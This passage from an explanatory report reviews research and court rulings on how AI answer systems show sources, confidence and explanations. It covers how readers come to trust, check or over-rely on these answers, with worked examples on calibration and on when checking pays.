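Shaw and Nave also did not measure how often people declined to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured this in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because text on the web seldom mentions them. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of these questions wrong. Stronger models such as GPT-5.5 often answered most of them correctly, so the experiments measure the effect of wrong advice but not how often models give it.

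In one experiment, people without AI advice declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could ask for it. In another, access to advice cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Financial incentives helped a little. When people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they asked for advice slightly less often and got 17% right instead of 10%. They still almost never declined to answer. A reminder of the stakes before every question raised the share who declined from 2% to 8%, compared with 41% among people who had the same reminders but no AI.

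The last experiment is the closest to an AI Overview, because the advice appeared without anyone asking for it. With no money at stake, 1% of people who saw the advice declined to answer, compared with 35% of those who didn't. Seeing an answer is therefore enough to make people far less likely to admit ignorance, even if they didn't choose to consult a chatbot.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their design rules out sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Those who had access to advice put their confidence at about 74 out of 100. Since gains and losses were equal, answering made sense for anyone who believed their chance of being right was above 50%. The participants' mistake was being so confident when they were right only 17% of the time.

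## Showing sources so that people can check them

Unlike the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments, most direct-answer systems show sources. Their designers have to decide how much of each source to show and where, which affects how hard it is to check an answer and what a reader may miss.

In an earlier example, a system writes "The Ostrey footbridge is 212 metres long" and cites the city engineers' page from before construction. Suppose that page has a table headed "Planned dimensions", with the entry "Length: 212 metres". The reader needs to see the word "planned" to judge the citation.

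| Display | What appears | Work it saves | What the reader may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline link | A marker after the sentence, which opens the page | Working out which page goes with the sentence | Everything on the page, unless they open it |
| Side panel | A list of cited pages beside the answer | Collecting the sources one by one | Which sentence each page should support |
| Preview | The page's title and a line or two, when the pointer rests on the marker | Leaving the answer to see what kind of page it is | The table, if the preview shows only the top of the page |
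| Quoted excerpt | "Length: 212 metres" | Searching the page for the figure | The heading above the table |
| Highlighted passage | The page, opened at the table with the entry marked | Scrolling | The heading, if they read only the marked words |
| Full document | The whole page, with nothing marked | Only finding the page | Nothing in principle, but they may give up before reaching the table |

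A quoted excerpt is the quickest to read, but the reader depends on the software to cut it in the right place. If the model writes the quotation itself, the wording may also be wrong. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* scored several methods on whether their quotations matched the source word for word, and its own method usually scored highest.

Designers often show references in more than one place. When Ouyang and Narechania examined nine systems in July 2025, all nine put references inside the text, six also used a sidebar, and five listed references at the foot of the answer. Seven responded when the user hovered over a reference, usually with a preview. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of research on generated text with evidence, identifies six citation styles, of which inline citations are again the most common for most tasks.

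*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out a weakness in how ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM show sources, with citations in the text and a list of sources at the side. Readers can reach every source but get no hint about which sentences are most likely to be wrong, so someone with time to check only two of thirteen claims has to guess which two to check.

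### What links do to trust

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the large experiment on references mentioned at the start. In March and April 2024, 4,927 American adults read answers that Google's system had generated to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was from 1 to 7, and the researchers combined these ratings into a trust score. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

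One randomly chosen group saw the plain text and learned that AI had written it. A second group saw the same text laid out as an ordinary Google snippet, with a note that AI had not written it. The other four groups each saw the text labelled as AI-written, with one addition.

| What people saw | Trust, compared with the plain AI answer | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| The same text, labelled as ordinary search | +0.04 | +0.14 |
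| Clickable references | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| An explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| The share of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |

These effects are small. The average score would rise by 0.09 if one person in eleven raised their score by a full point and nobody else changed theirs. The label's effect on trust may be due to chance. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled people among the groups, differences at least as large as the label's appeared 27% of the time, compared with 3% for references.

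Within two of the groups, trust varied more than the averages show. The helpfulness figures were invented, and trust was 0.21 lower when they were between 5% and 35% than when they were between 65% and 95%. In the highlighting group, green marked statements for which Google had found similar content, and orange marked those for which it had found different content or none. Trust was 0.34 lower for answers with only orange than for answers with both colours.

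The best-known result is that trust was only 0.02 lower for answers with a bad reference, and even that difference could be chance. For seven of the nine questions, the researchers made a second version of the answer by replacing one reference with a broken link (five cases) or an irrelevant page (two cases). Each person saw the bad version for three of the seven. The plausible drop in trust ranges from roughly zero to about 0.05, so answers with a bad reference kept at least about half of the trust that references added.

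The experiment was a weak test of whether people can tell good references from bad ones. The answer text was the same in both versions, so a bad link did not make it less true, and the other links still worked. People in the reference group made only about one extra click for every three answers, so few of them can have opened the bad link. The result is better evidence that links reassure people who don't open them.

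The two questions left out of this comparison are more worrying because Google's own answers to them were faulty. The answer about fighting inflation included higher government spending and tax cuts, which are used against deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References clearly raised trust for only three of the nine questions, including the one about inflation.

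Li and Aral measured trust and willingness to share, so their results can't show whether references made people better or worse at spotting errors.

### Whether links help people catch errors

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a reply from "Theta", an invented chatbot that was wrong half the time. The reply was a single sentence, either alone or with an explanation, three web addresses, or both.

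| Added to Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Questions answered correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 64 seconds |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 79 seconds |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 82 seconds |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but added about 20 seconds per question. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction in accepted wrong answers. People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

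People opened at least one link about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Some of that difference may be because careful or suspicious people click more. But even people who opened a link were wrong nearly two-thirds of the time in these cases. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but each link led to a whole page without marking the relevant fact.

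Citations were also more useful for catching errors in this experiment than they would be in ordinary use. Kim and colleagues took Theta's text from ChatGPT and the links from Perplexity, so a wrong answer usually came with pages that could correct it. A real system may instead cite the page it copied the mistake from.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People could see the evidence against these three answers without opening anything, yet they accepted them 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. With only three contradictory explanations, the gap may partly reflect the questions themselves.

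### The full document, three passages or an explanation

If a whole page is too much to search, a designer can show only the relevant passages or have a model explain them. To compare these options, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 American adults to check details that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened species. The details included where a study took place and what it found, and the researchers made about 30% of them wrong, for example by replacing motion-activated cameras with drones.

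Each person had one of three aids: the full article, the three paragraphs that a keyword search matched most closely to the answer, or a language model's explanation. The two acceptance columns below are estimates based on the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Aid | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly | Time per correct judgement |
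|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 85.7% | 46 seconds |
| Three passages | 84% | 19% | 83.1% | 33 seconds |
| Model's explanation | 98% | 60% | 80.8% | 25 seconds |

The differences in overall accuracy could have been due to chance, and all three groups were about equally confident. But people with the explanation missed far more errors. Among 100 answers, they would miss about 18 of the 30 wrong ones, compared with 8 for people with the full article and 6 for people with the passages. The explanation group's overall score stayed high only because they hardly ever rejected a right answer.

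The passages seem to have made people more suspicious of answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. With either the passages or the full article, the share of right answers that people accepted was about 65 percentage points higher than the share of wrong answers they accepted. With the explanation, the difference was less than 40 points. The passages therefore saved 13 seconds per judgement with little drawback in this test. They may work less well when an answer combines information from several parts of a document. People with the full article did best on lists and summaries, such as the main threats to an animal.

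Participants had a false reason to trust the explanations. Irons and colleagues told them that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but had instructed the model to justify every answer. Its explanations sometimes identified wrong answers anyway. A model told to look for errors might have helped people catch more of them. The result applies more closely to someone who asks a chatbot to defend what it has just written.

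### Evidence in the same window

Irons and colleagues analysed only articles for which people had looked at the material, so their analysis describes how well people judge once they have a source in front of them. Getting people to look is a separate problem. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen as the answer. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill will never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false, and half of its verdicts were wrong. With each verdict, it gave its certainty as a percentage and two documents that people could open on the page with a click.

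Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened one. This group checked sources far more than participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues did. The documents were easier to reach, but the task also drew attention to them, because participants had to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. They made the appropriate choice about 69% of the time, if asking for more research counts as the correct response to a wrong verdict. They had up to five minutes per claim, and the whole study took half an hour on average.

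The 35.7% isn't directly comparable to the 68–83% of wrong answers that people accepted from Theta, because Theta's users had to commit to an answer, whereas these participants could ask for more research. There was also no comparison group without the documents, so it's unclear how much they helped. The researchers had removed the names of the sources and told people to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. Several participants complained that they couldn't fully trust a document without knowing where it came from, and some took statistics as a sign of a good source.

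Two-thirds of the participants also received a written explanation of either the verdict or the system's uncertainty. Slightly more than half of this group opened every document, compared with 83% of those who had no explanation, yet both groups used wrong verdicts about equally often. Explanations did much more harm in the study by Irons and colleagues, where people had no article to compare them with. Here, the explanations may have misled fewer people because they quoted from documents that readers could open straight away, although neither study tested this directly.

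A similar approach seems to help with chatbots that analyse data. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations opened a floating window showing the steps and results behind a claim. With these citations, people rated correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate than without any explanation. For incorrect claims, the citations also worked better than showing the program code, presumably because the window was easier to understand.

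### Faults that a link does not reveal

Readers can use links to check individual claims, but they can still miss weaknesses in the answer as a whole. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked 21 crowd workers to compare pairs of answers. The better answer drew on relevant passages, while the worse one covered only part of the topic or came from the model's memory. The workers trusted the better answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons.

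They then saw the same pairs with notes that listed supporting passages, linked each statement to a source, or named topics the answer had left out. With the notes, they trusted the better answer more in 165 comparisons. The links moved the most choices from the worse answer to the better one (27 in 100 comparisons), followed by the passages (23) and the missing topics (19).

The notes were accurate and blunt. One type included the phrase "no traceable origin" to describe the worse answer. Even so, in 135 of the 300 comparisons the workers preferred the worse answer or had no preference. Some found the worse answer clearer or more practical, and others thought sources didn't matter for a question of taste, such as which Marvel film is best. Their choice wasn't always a mistake, because an answer from memory can be true.

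These numbers are uncertain because six of the workers made 60% of the judgements. Łajewska and Balog also asked each worker the same question again straight after adding the notes, which may have encouraged workers to change their minds.

A one-sided answer is even harder to detect from its links. For *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 American adults an imitation page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Most people also saw an AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms. Everything in the summary was also in the results.

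Compared with people who saw no summary, those who read about the product's benefits had attitudes 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale, and those who read about its harms had attitudes 0.40 points less favourable. The summary of harms also made people less willing to consume the product, but the effect of the summary of benefits on their intentions could be due to chance.

Where the summary appeared on the page mattered less than whether it appeared at all. Moving it from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes by 0.15 points for benefits and 0.26 points for harms, and only the difference for harms was clear on its own. Position had no clear effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

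The results were not clickable, and people saw the page without searching for anything, so the effect may differ in ordinary use. But the summary shifted opinions even though the opposing evidence was on the same page. An accurate citation for every sentence would not have revealed what the summary left out.

### Do citations make answers safer?

The usual argument for citations is that readers can use them to catch wrong claims. This works only if the cited page reveals the error and the reader opens the page and notices the mismatch.

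Checking that "the link supports the claim", as people often state the first premise, catches only claims that the page doesn't contain. If the page has the same mistake, opening it makthe reader more confident in a wrong answer. In the February news test, about a third of the errors came from related pages with different details, and many of those pages would have matched the wrong answer. A page cited for an answer from memory can do the same, creating what van Dort and Heuss call "an illusion of verifiability". None of the audits described so far reports how often the page cited for a wrong claim would show that the claim is wrong.

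How often readers open a source depends heavily on the setting. People opened links for about a quarter of Theta's answers, and the field experiment on Google suggests a much lower rate in ordinary searches. Most people opened everything when the evidence was on the same screen and their task was to judge it. People caught most errors when they had an article or three passages in front of them, but when Theta made an error, those who opened one of its links usually still gave the wrong answer.

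In an invented example, a system makes 100 wrong claims, and half of them cite a page that would expose the error. If readers open a quarter of the cited pages and notice three-quarters of the mismatches there, they catch about 9 of the 100 errors. If they noticed every mismatch on the pages they opened, they would still catch only 12 or 13. If the system instead showed the relevant passage beside each claim, and readers looked at 90% of the passages and still noticed three-quarters of the mismatches, they would catch about 34. They couldn't catch more than 50 this way, because the other half of the claims cite pages that don't expose the error.

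Links can undo this gain by reassuring readers. If they led readers to accept 10 wrong claims that they would otherwise have doubted, that would outweigh the 9 errors readers caught by checking. Li and Aral's trust scores can't be converted into a count of wrong claims accepted. With Theta, adding sources to a bare answer cut the share of wrong answers that people accepted by 10 percentage points, but there the pages usually exposed the error.

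## Showing confidence and doubt

Readers can't check everything, so it would help if the system marked the answers they should doubt. The uncertainty highlighting in Li and Aral's experiment lowered trust, but that is an improvement only if people lose trust mainly in wrong answers. A system may assign high confidence to wrong answers, a problem that better wording can't fix. Even when its confidence matches its accuracy, readers may misunderstand the label or percentage that conveys it.

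### Calibration error

A system is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. *Calibration error* measures how far a system falls short of this. Researchers group its answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

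calibration error = sum over all groups of (answers in the group / all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

The vertical bars mean that a gap counts the same in either direction. Here is an invented example with 100 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 38 | 76% | 14 points | 7 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points | 3 points |
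| 30% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 15 points | 3 points |

The system's average confidence is 72% and 65% of its answers are correct, a gap of 7 percentage points. Its calibration error is larger, at 13 points, because the system is overconfident about most answers and underconfident about the last 20, and these errors partly cancel out in the averages.

If the system in the table gave every answer 65% confidence, its calibration error would be zero, but readers couldn't tell which answers to check. A system also needs *discrimination*, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The system's actual confidence levels score 64%, counting ties as half.

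Calibration is easier to fix than discrimination. The designers could relabel the three groups 76%, 60% and 45%, which would remove the calibration error on these answers but leave discrimination at 64%. The new labels might also be wrong for other kinds of questions, since a system that is right 76% of the time on trivia may do much worse on questions about this morning's news.

### Where the confidence comes from

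A system can base its confidence on the model's internal probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, the model's own statement of its confidence, or agreement between web pages. Each can indicate high confidence even when the page behind the answer is wrong. For example, if a typing error on the city engineers' page gives the length of the 212-metre Ostrey footbridge as 221 metres, the system could report the wrong length with high confidence.

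A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter A can serve as the model's confidence in option A. Confidence in a written answer is harder to measure, because the model may divide its probability between "221 metres", "221 m" and "just over 220 metres", so a low probability may reflect a choice of wording. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true or false, and using the probability of "true". But a model that has been given the engineers' page is likely to give 221 a high probability. It might give a lower one if it had learned the right length in training, which is unlikely for an obscure bridge.

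Another method is to ask the same question ten times and count how often the most common answer appears. This can expose a figure the model made up, but not one that all ten runs copy from the engineers' page. Repeating the search as well as the writing is a stricter test, because different runs often find different pages, as Jiang and colleagues showed for ChatGPT. Repeating both ten times costs about ten times as much as answering once.

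The simplest method is to have the model state its confidence, as a percentage or in words. This works even when a company doesn't reveal the model's probabilities. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) note in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that earlier research found stated confidence less accurate than reading the probabilities directly. In the bridge example, the model has good reason to state high confidence, since the page comes from the people who look after the bridge.

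Agreement between sources has the best chance of exposing the slip because it compares the page with something outside it. If three pages each have a 10% chance of being wrong, independently, all three will be wrong in 1 case out of 1,000. But if two of them copied the figure from the engineers, all three will be wrong in 100. Counting pages can also favour old information. If the city lengthened the bridge last month, ten older pages will outnumber the one that is up to date.

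In the February news test, the systems commonly made errors by drawing on related pages with different details. A confidence signal based only on the model may well be high for these answers, because the model copied the page correctly.

### What readers can tell from the text

Steyvers and colleagues compared how well models and readers could tell right answers from wrong ones. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, according to UC Irvine (2025), the lead researcher's university. In the first experiment, 122 American adults saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's own probabilities.

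| Model and questions | Discrimination by the model's probabilities | Discrimination by readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, short trivia answers | 78% | 59% |

The models' probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information that did not reach the reader. People also had a much larger calibration error than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

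The choice of questions probably exaggerated both gaps. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50–63% of the time. People who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would look overconfident on these questions. Including many low-confidence questions also makes it easier to separate right answers from wrong ones using a model's probabilities. The models are old, and none searched the web.

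A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations typically had 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version had only the statement of confidence, which was about nine words long.

People understood the phrases, and their confidence rose and fell with them. Longer explanations also raised their confidence but did not help them judge the answers. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement, a difference that could easily be chance. Direct-answer systems often write several paragraphs in reply to a simple question, so the same effect could make people trust their answers more than they should.

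Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's probabilities, with "I am not sure" appearing only when the probability was low. To do this, they kept only the ratings for which the wording already fit. Both gaps narrowed, but nobody in the experiment used a system that consistently worked this way.

Judging the answers better did not help people get more questions right. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Readers can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one, so a warning should help more when they can open the sources or search again.

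### Labels, percentages and sources

The project that included Warren and colleagues' survey of chatbot users also included an experiment with 5,151 American adults in June 2025. Each person spent at least 30 seconds looking at a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block or the usual dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong. The wrong dose, for instance, started at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

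Some people saw the answer alone. Others saw it with one of five additions:

- a small label giving high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources, with wording such as "Plant experts agree" or a suggestion to double-check

Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw some sign of confidence, right answers averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. High-confidence answers also averaged 3.77, and low-confidence ones 3.62. The confidence shown affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, even though high and low confidence appeared with both right and wrong answers.

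The differences between the displays were small. Trust was highest with the small label and lowest with the percentage, but no display clearly raised or lowered trust compared with the answer alone. The effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy did not clearly differ between topics, so this analysis doesn't support the paper's suggestion that confidence signals were less effective for medical questions.

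The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Among those who had seen a sign of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The type of display people had seen no longer made a clear difference to their trust. This is not strong evidence against confidence signals, since they are meant to help people before they know whether an answer is right.

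The experiment's design is a better reason for caution. Each person saw one static screenshot and had nothing at stake. More importantly, the signals were unrelated to whether the answers were right, so the experiment shows how people react to a signal but not whether an accurate one would help them.

Warren and colleagues found that people lost more trust after a confident wrong answer than after a doubtful right one, and suggest that systems should err on the side of caution. That may protect a company's reputation, but readers who see too many warnings on good answers may ignore the warnings or reject correct answers. Trust may also fall less in everyday use. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked mostly German and Swiss participants how false answers had affected their trust. Of these, 49% reported no change, 20% a small drop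 and 31% a large one. Some of those who reported a large drop seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example of a false answer.

In interviews, eight people aged 16 to 29 disagreed about what "confidence" meant. The label "85% confident" on an answer with 20 claims could therefore mean different things to different readers.

| What the reader thinks 85% means | What the reader may conclude |
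|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | It is probably all correct |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | About three of the 20 claims are wrong |
| 85% of the answer comes from the cited source | Most of it is as reliable as the source |
| The system has already checked the answer | There is no need to check it again |

Several interviewees switched between meanings during their interviews. Most preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, but a precise number is of little use if readers don't know what it measures. Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what the figure means and what it is based on.

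One interviewee suggested marking the doubtful parts of an answer instead of giving one score for the whole. This would show readers where to start checking. However, in an experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, highlighting uncertain text made people accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

### Explanations that create false trust

An explanation also affects people's confidence in an answer, whether or not it mentions doubt. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of explanation on problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who could follow the explanations but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

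Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw one addition, which was the model's *reasoning trace* (the working it writes before answering), a summary of the trace, an explanation with arguments that the answer was right, or an explanation with arguments for and against it.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
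|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

The paper's summary makes stronger claims than these figures support. It describes reasoning traces as persuasive but uninformative, and arguments for and against as the only kind of explanation that really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the table, people told them apart equally well with reasoning traces and with arguments for and against. Only the one-sided explanation made people accept more wrong answers than they did with no explanation.

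Palod and colleagues define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest among people who saw no explanation (47.3%) and lowest among those who saw both sides (40.9%). Each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgements, so even the fall in the acceptance rate for wrong answers, from 54.2% to 46.9%, could easily be chance.

The result for one-sided explanations is more convincing because it agrees with other research. When Irons and colleagues had a model justify every answer, people missed far more errors than when they had the article itself. In the exam study, people said 83% of the time that one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for reasoning traces. But a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards, so they could not show how DeepSeek R1 had reached its answers.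 People's sense that they understand an answer is therefore a poor guide to whether it is right.

Arguments on both sides could also be useful in cited answers. For the footbridge, a system might point out that the engineers' page gives the length as 212 metres but describes it as planned. A reader would learn more from this than from a "medium confidence" label.

### Declining to answer

A system can decline to answer when its confidence is low. Developers can encourage or discourage this through the way they score answers in training and testing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a refusal earns none, a model will score higher on average by guessing than by refusing if it has any chance of being right. For example, a model with a 40% chance of being right averages 0.4 points by guessing and zero by refusing. Suzgun and colleagues scored refusals the same as wrong answers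 in their free-response news test.

Now suppose a wrong answer loses three points. The same guess, with a 40% chance of being right, loses 1.4 points on average (0.4 minus 3 × 0.6), so the model does better by declining. Answering scores better than declining only if the chance of being right is above 75%. More generally, if a wrong answer loses *c* points, the threshold is *c* / (1 + *c*).

The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. In an earlier example, one system answered all 100 questions and got 80 right, while another answered only 75 and got 70 right.

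| Cost of a wrong answer | System that answers everything | System that declines 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 80 | 70 |
| 1 point | 60 | 65 |
| 3 points | 20 | 55 |

The more cautious system scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than two-thirds of a point. No single penalty suits every question, because some errors do more harm than others.

A penalty for wrong answers works as intended only if the system's confidence is well calibrated. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses four, and declining scores zero. The system should then answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%. The system in the first table would answer the 50 questions on which it has 90% confidence. It would get 38 right and 12 wrong and score −10, which is worse than if it had declined them all. It would also still answer when a wrong page has made it confident.

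Declining to answer too often makes a system less useful, as with the Icelandic service when it could use only its archive. A partial answer can be better than a refusal. If the system finds only the planned length of the footbridge, it can give that figure and say that it found none for the finished bridge.

Seeing a system decline to answer might also make readers more willing to admit that they don't know. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people declined to answer far more often when they saw no AI advice. Seeing a system decline is different from seeing no advice, so the effect might be smaller.

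### General disclaimers

A simpler approach is to put the same warning on every answer, such as "AI can make mistakes." The warning may remind readers that errors happen, but it can't show them where the errors are. If it lowers readers' confidence in every answer by the same amount, their confidence may better match how often the answers are right, but they will be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

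Google made a related argument in a German court, saying that users know they shouldn't trust AI-generated information blindly and can check the links. Two publishing companies had sued over AI Overviews that appeared in January 2026, when someone searched for one company's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overviews associated the publishers with subscription traps and other dubious practices. The first source they cited was a law firm's warning about a different business, and the warning did not mention the publishers.

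The Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ruled against Google on 28 May. It held that an AI Overview is Google's own statement, because the overview evaluates web pages, combines their content in new words and, in this case, made claims that none of the linked pages made. German law protects search engines from much of the liability for pages they merely list, but the court found that this protection did not apply. It also noted that Google could compare its text with the underlying pages and had not done so even after the publishers complained.

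The court accepted that users may be able to check the links, but held that this doesn't normally remove liability for a false statement, just as a newspaper can be liable for a misleading headline that the article corrects. The judges added that an AI Overview would be much less useful if everyone had to treat it as unreliable and check every link.

The ruling leaves open whether a prominent disclaimer would have helped Google. The court observed that the AI Overviews contained no hint that they might be unreliable, so the result might have been different if they had. But its reasoning about the links suggests that a general warning might not be enough. By the time of the hearing, Google's answer had changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. Unlike a general disclaimer, this warning identifies a particular mistake.

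The decision is an interim injunction, a temporary order made before any full trial, and the court rejected part of the publishers' request. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported in June that the ruling was not final and that Google would appeal. Google said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. There seems to be no decision on an appeal yet. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

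Other German courts have faced similar questions. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares the Munich ruling with another decision and finds that the courts took different approaches but agreed that if people understand an AI system's output as the provider's own statement, the provider is in principle liable as if it had written the text itself.

*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that a court in Aachen has since issued an interim injunction over AI Mode. AI Mode had told people who searched for a doctor's name that he had a criminal conviction and had been involved in several employment lawsuits. The information was about another former professor. The doctor explained the mix-up to Google on the day he learned of it, and Google replied that it would take no action.

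## Checking an answer before relying on it

A court can order a company to withdraw a false answer, but only after someone has noticed the error. Google has said that AI Overviews tell people when it is important to consult an expert or verify the information. But Gregory reports in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that the Guardian found Google was playing down its health warnings. Readers therefore have to decide for themselves when to check.

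A warning can miss what an answer leaves out, as with Google's AI Overviews on liver tests. The answers gave ranges without explaining that they depend on age, sex, ethnicity, medication and other illnesses, according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*. In January 2026, after an investigation by the Guardian, Google removed the AI Overviews for two searches about the "normal range" of liver tests, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026).

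Suppose a woman of 34 gets a blood test result that puts her ALT, a liver enzyme, at 42 units per litre. She asks a direct-answer system for the normal range and reads: "ALT is an enzyme found mainly in the liver. The normal range is 10 to 50 units per litre. Hard exercise can raise it for a few days." The second sentence links to a hospital's page. The page and its numbers are invented, but the problem is realistic. She could check the answer in six steps:

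1. Decide whether a mistake would cost enough to justify a check.
2. Find the claim that her decision depends on.
3. Look for a wrong assumption in the question.
4. Open the cited page and find the passage.
5. Compare its date, place and scope with the question.
6. Look for a source that doesn't depend on the cited page.

### Whether a check is worth the time

A check pays, on average, if

chance of an error × loss from relying on it × chance that the check catches it > cost of the check

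Readers can measure both the effort of checking an answer and the harm of relying on a wrong one in minutes. To measure the harm, they can ask how much time they would give up to avoid it.

| | Release year of a film, out of curiosity | Normal range for the liver test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Loss from relying on a wrong answer | 5 minutes | 80 hours |
| Chance that the check catches the error | 50% | 50% |
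| Value of the check | 15 seconds | 4 hours |
| Cost of the check | 1 minute | 10 minutes |

The 10% is close to the error rate that Oumi found for AI Overviews on short factual questions. The 50% is a guess. In the experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people with the full article caught about three-quarters of the errors, but a cited page may contain the same error as the answer.

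With these two rates, a check is worth making if a mistake would waste more than 20 times as much time as the check takes, or more than 20 minutes for a one-minute check. The time lost to a mistake is usually the hardest figure to estimate, but the decision is often clear without a precise estimate. If only one wrong answer in 20 about the liver test led to any harm, the value of checking would fall from 4 hours to 12 minutes, which is still slightly more than the time the check takes.

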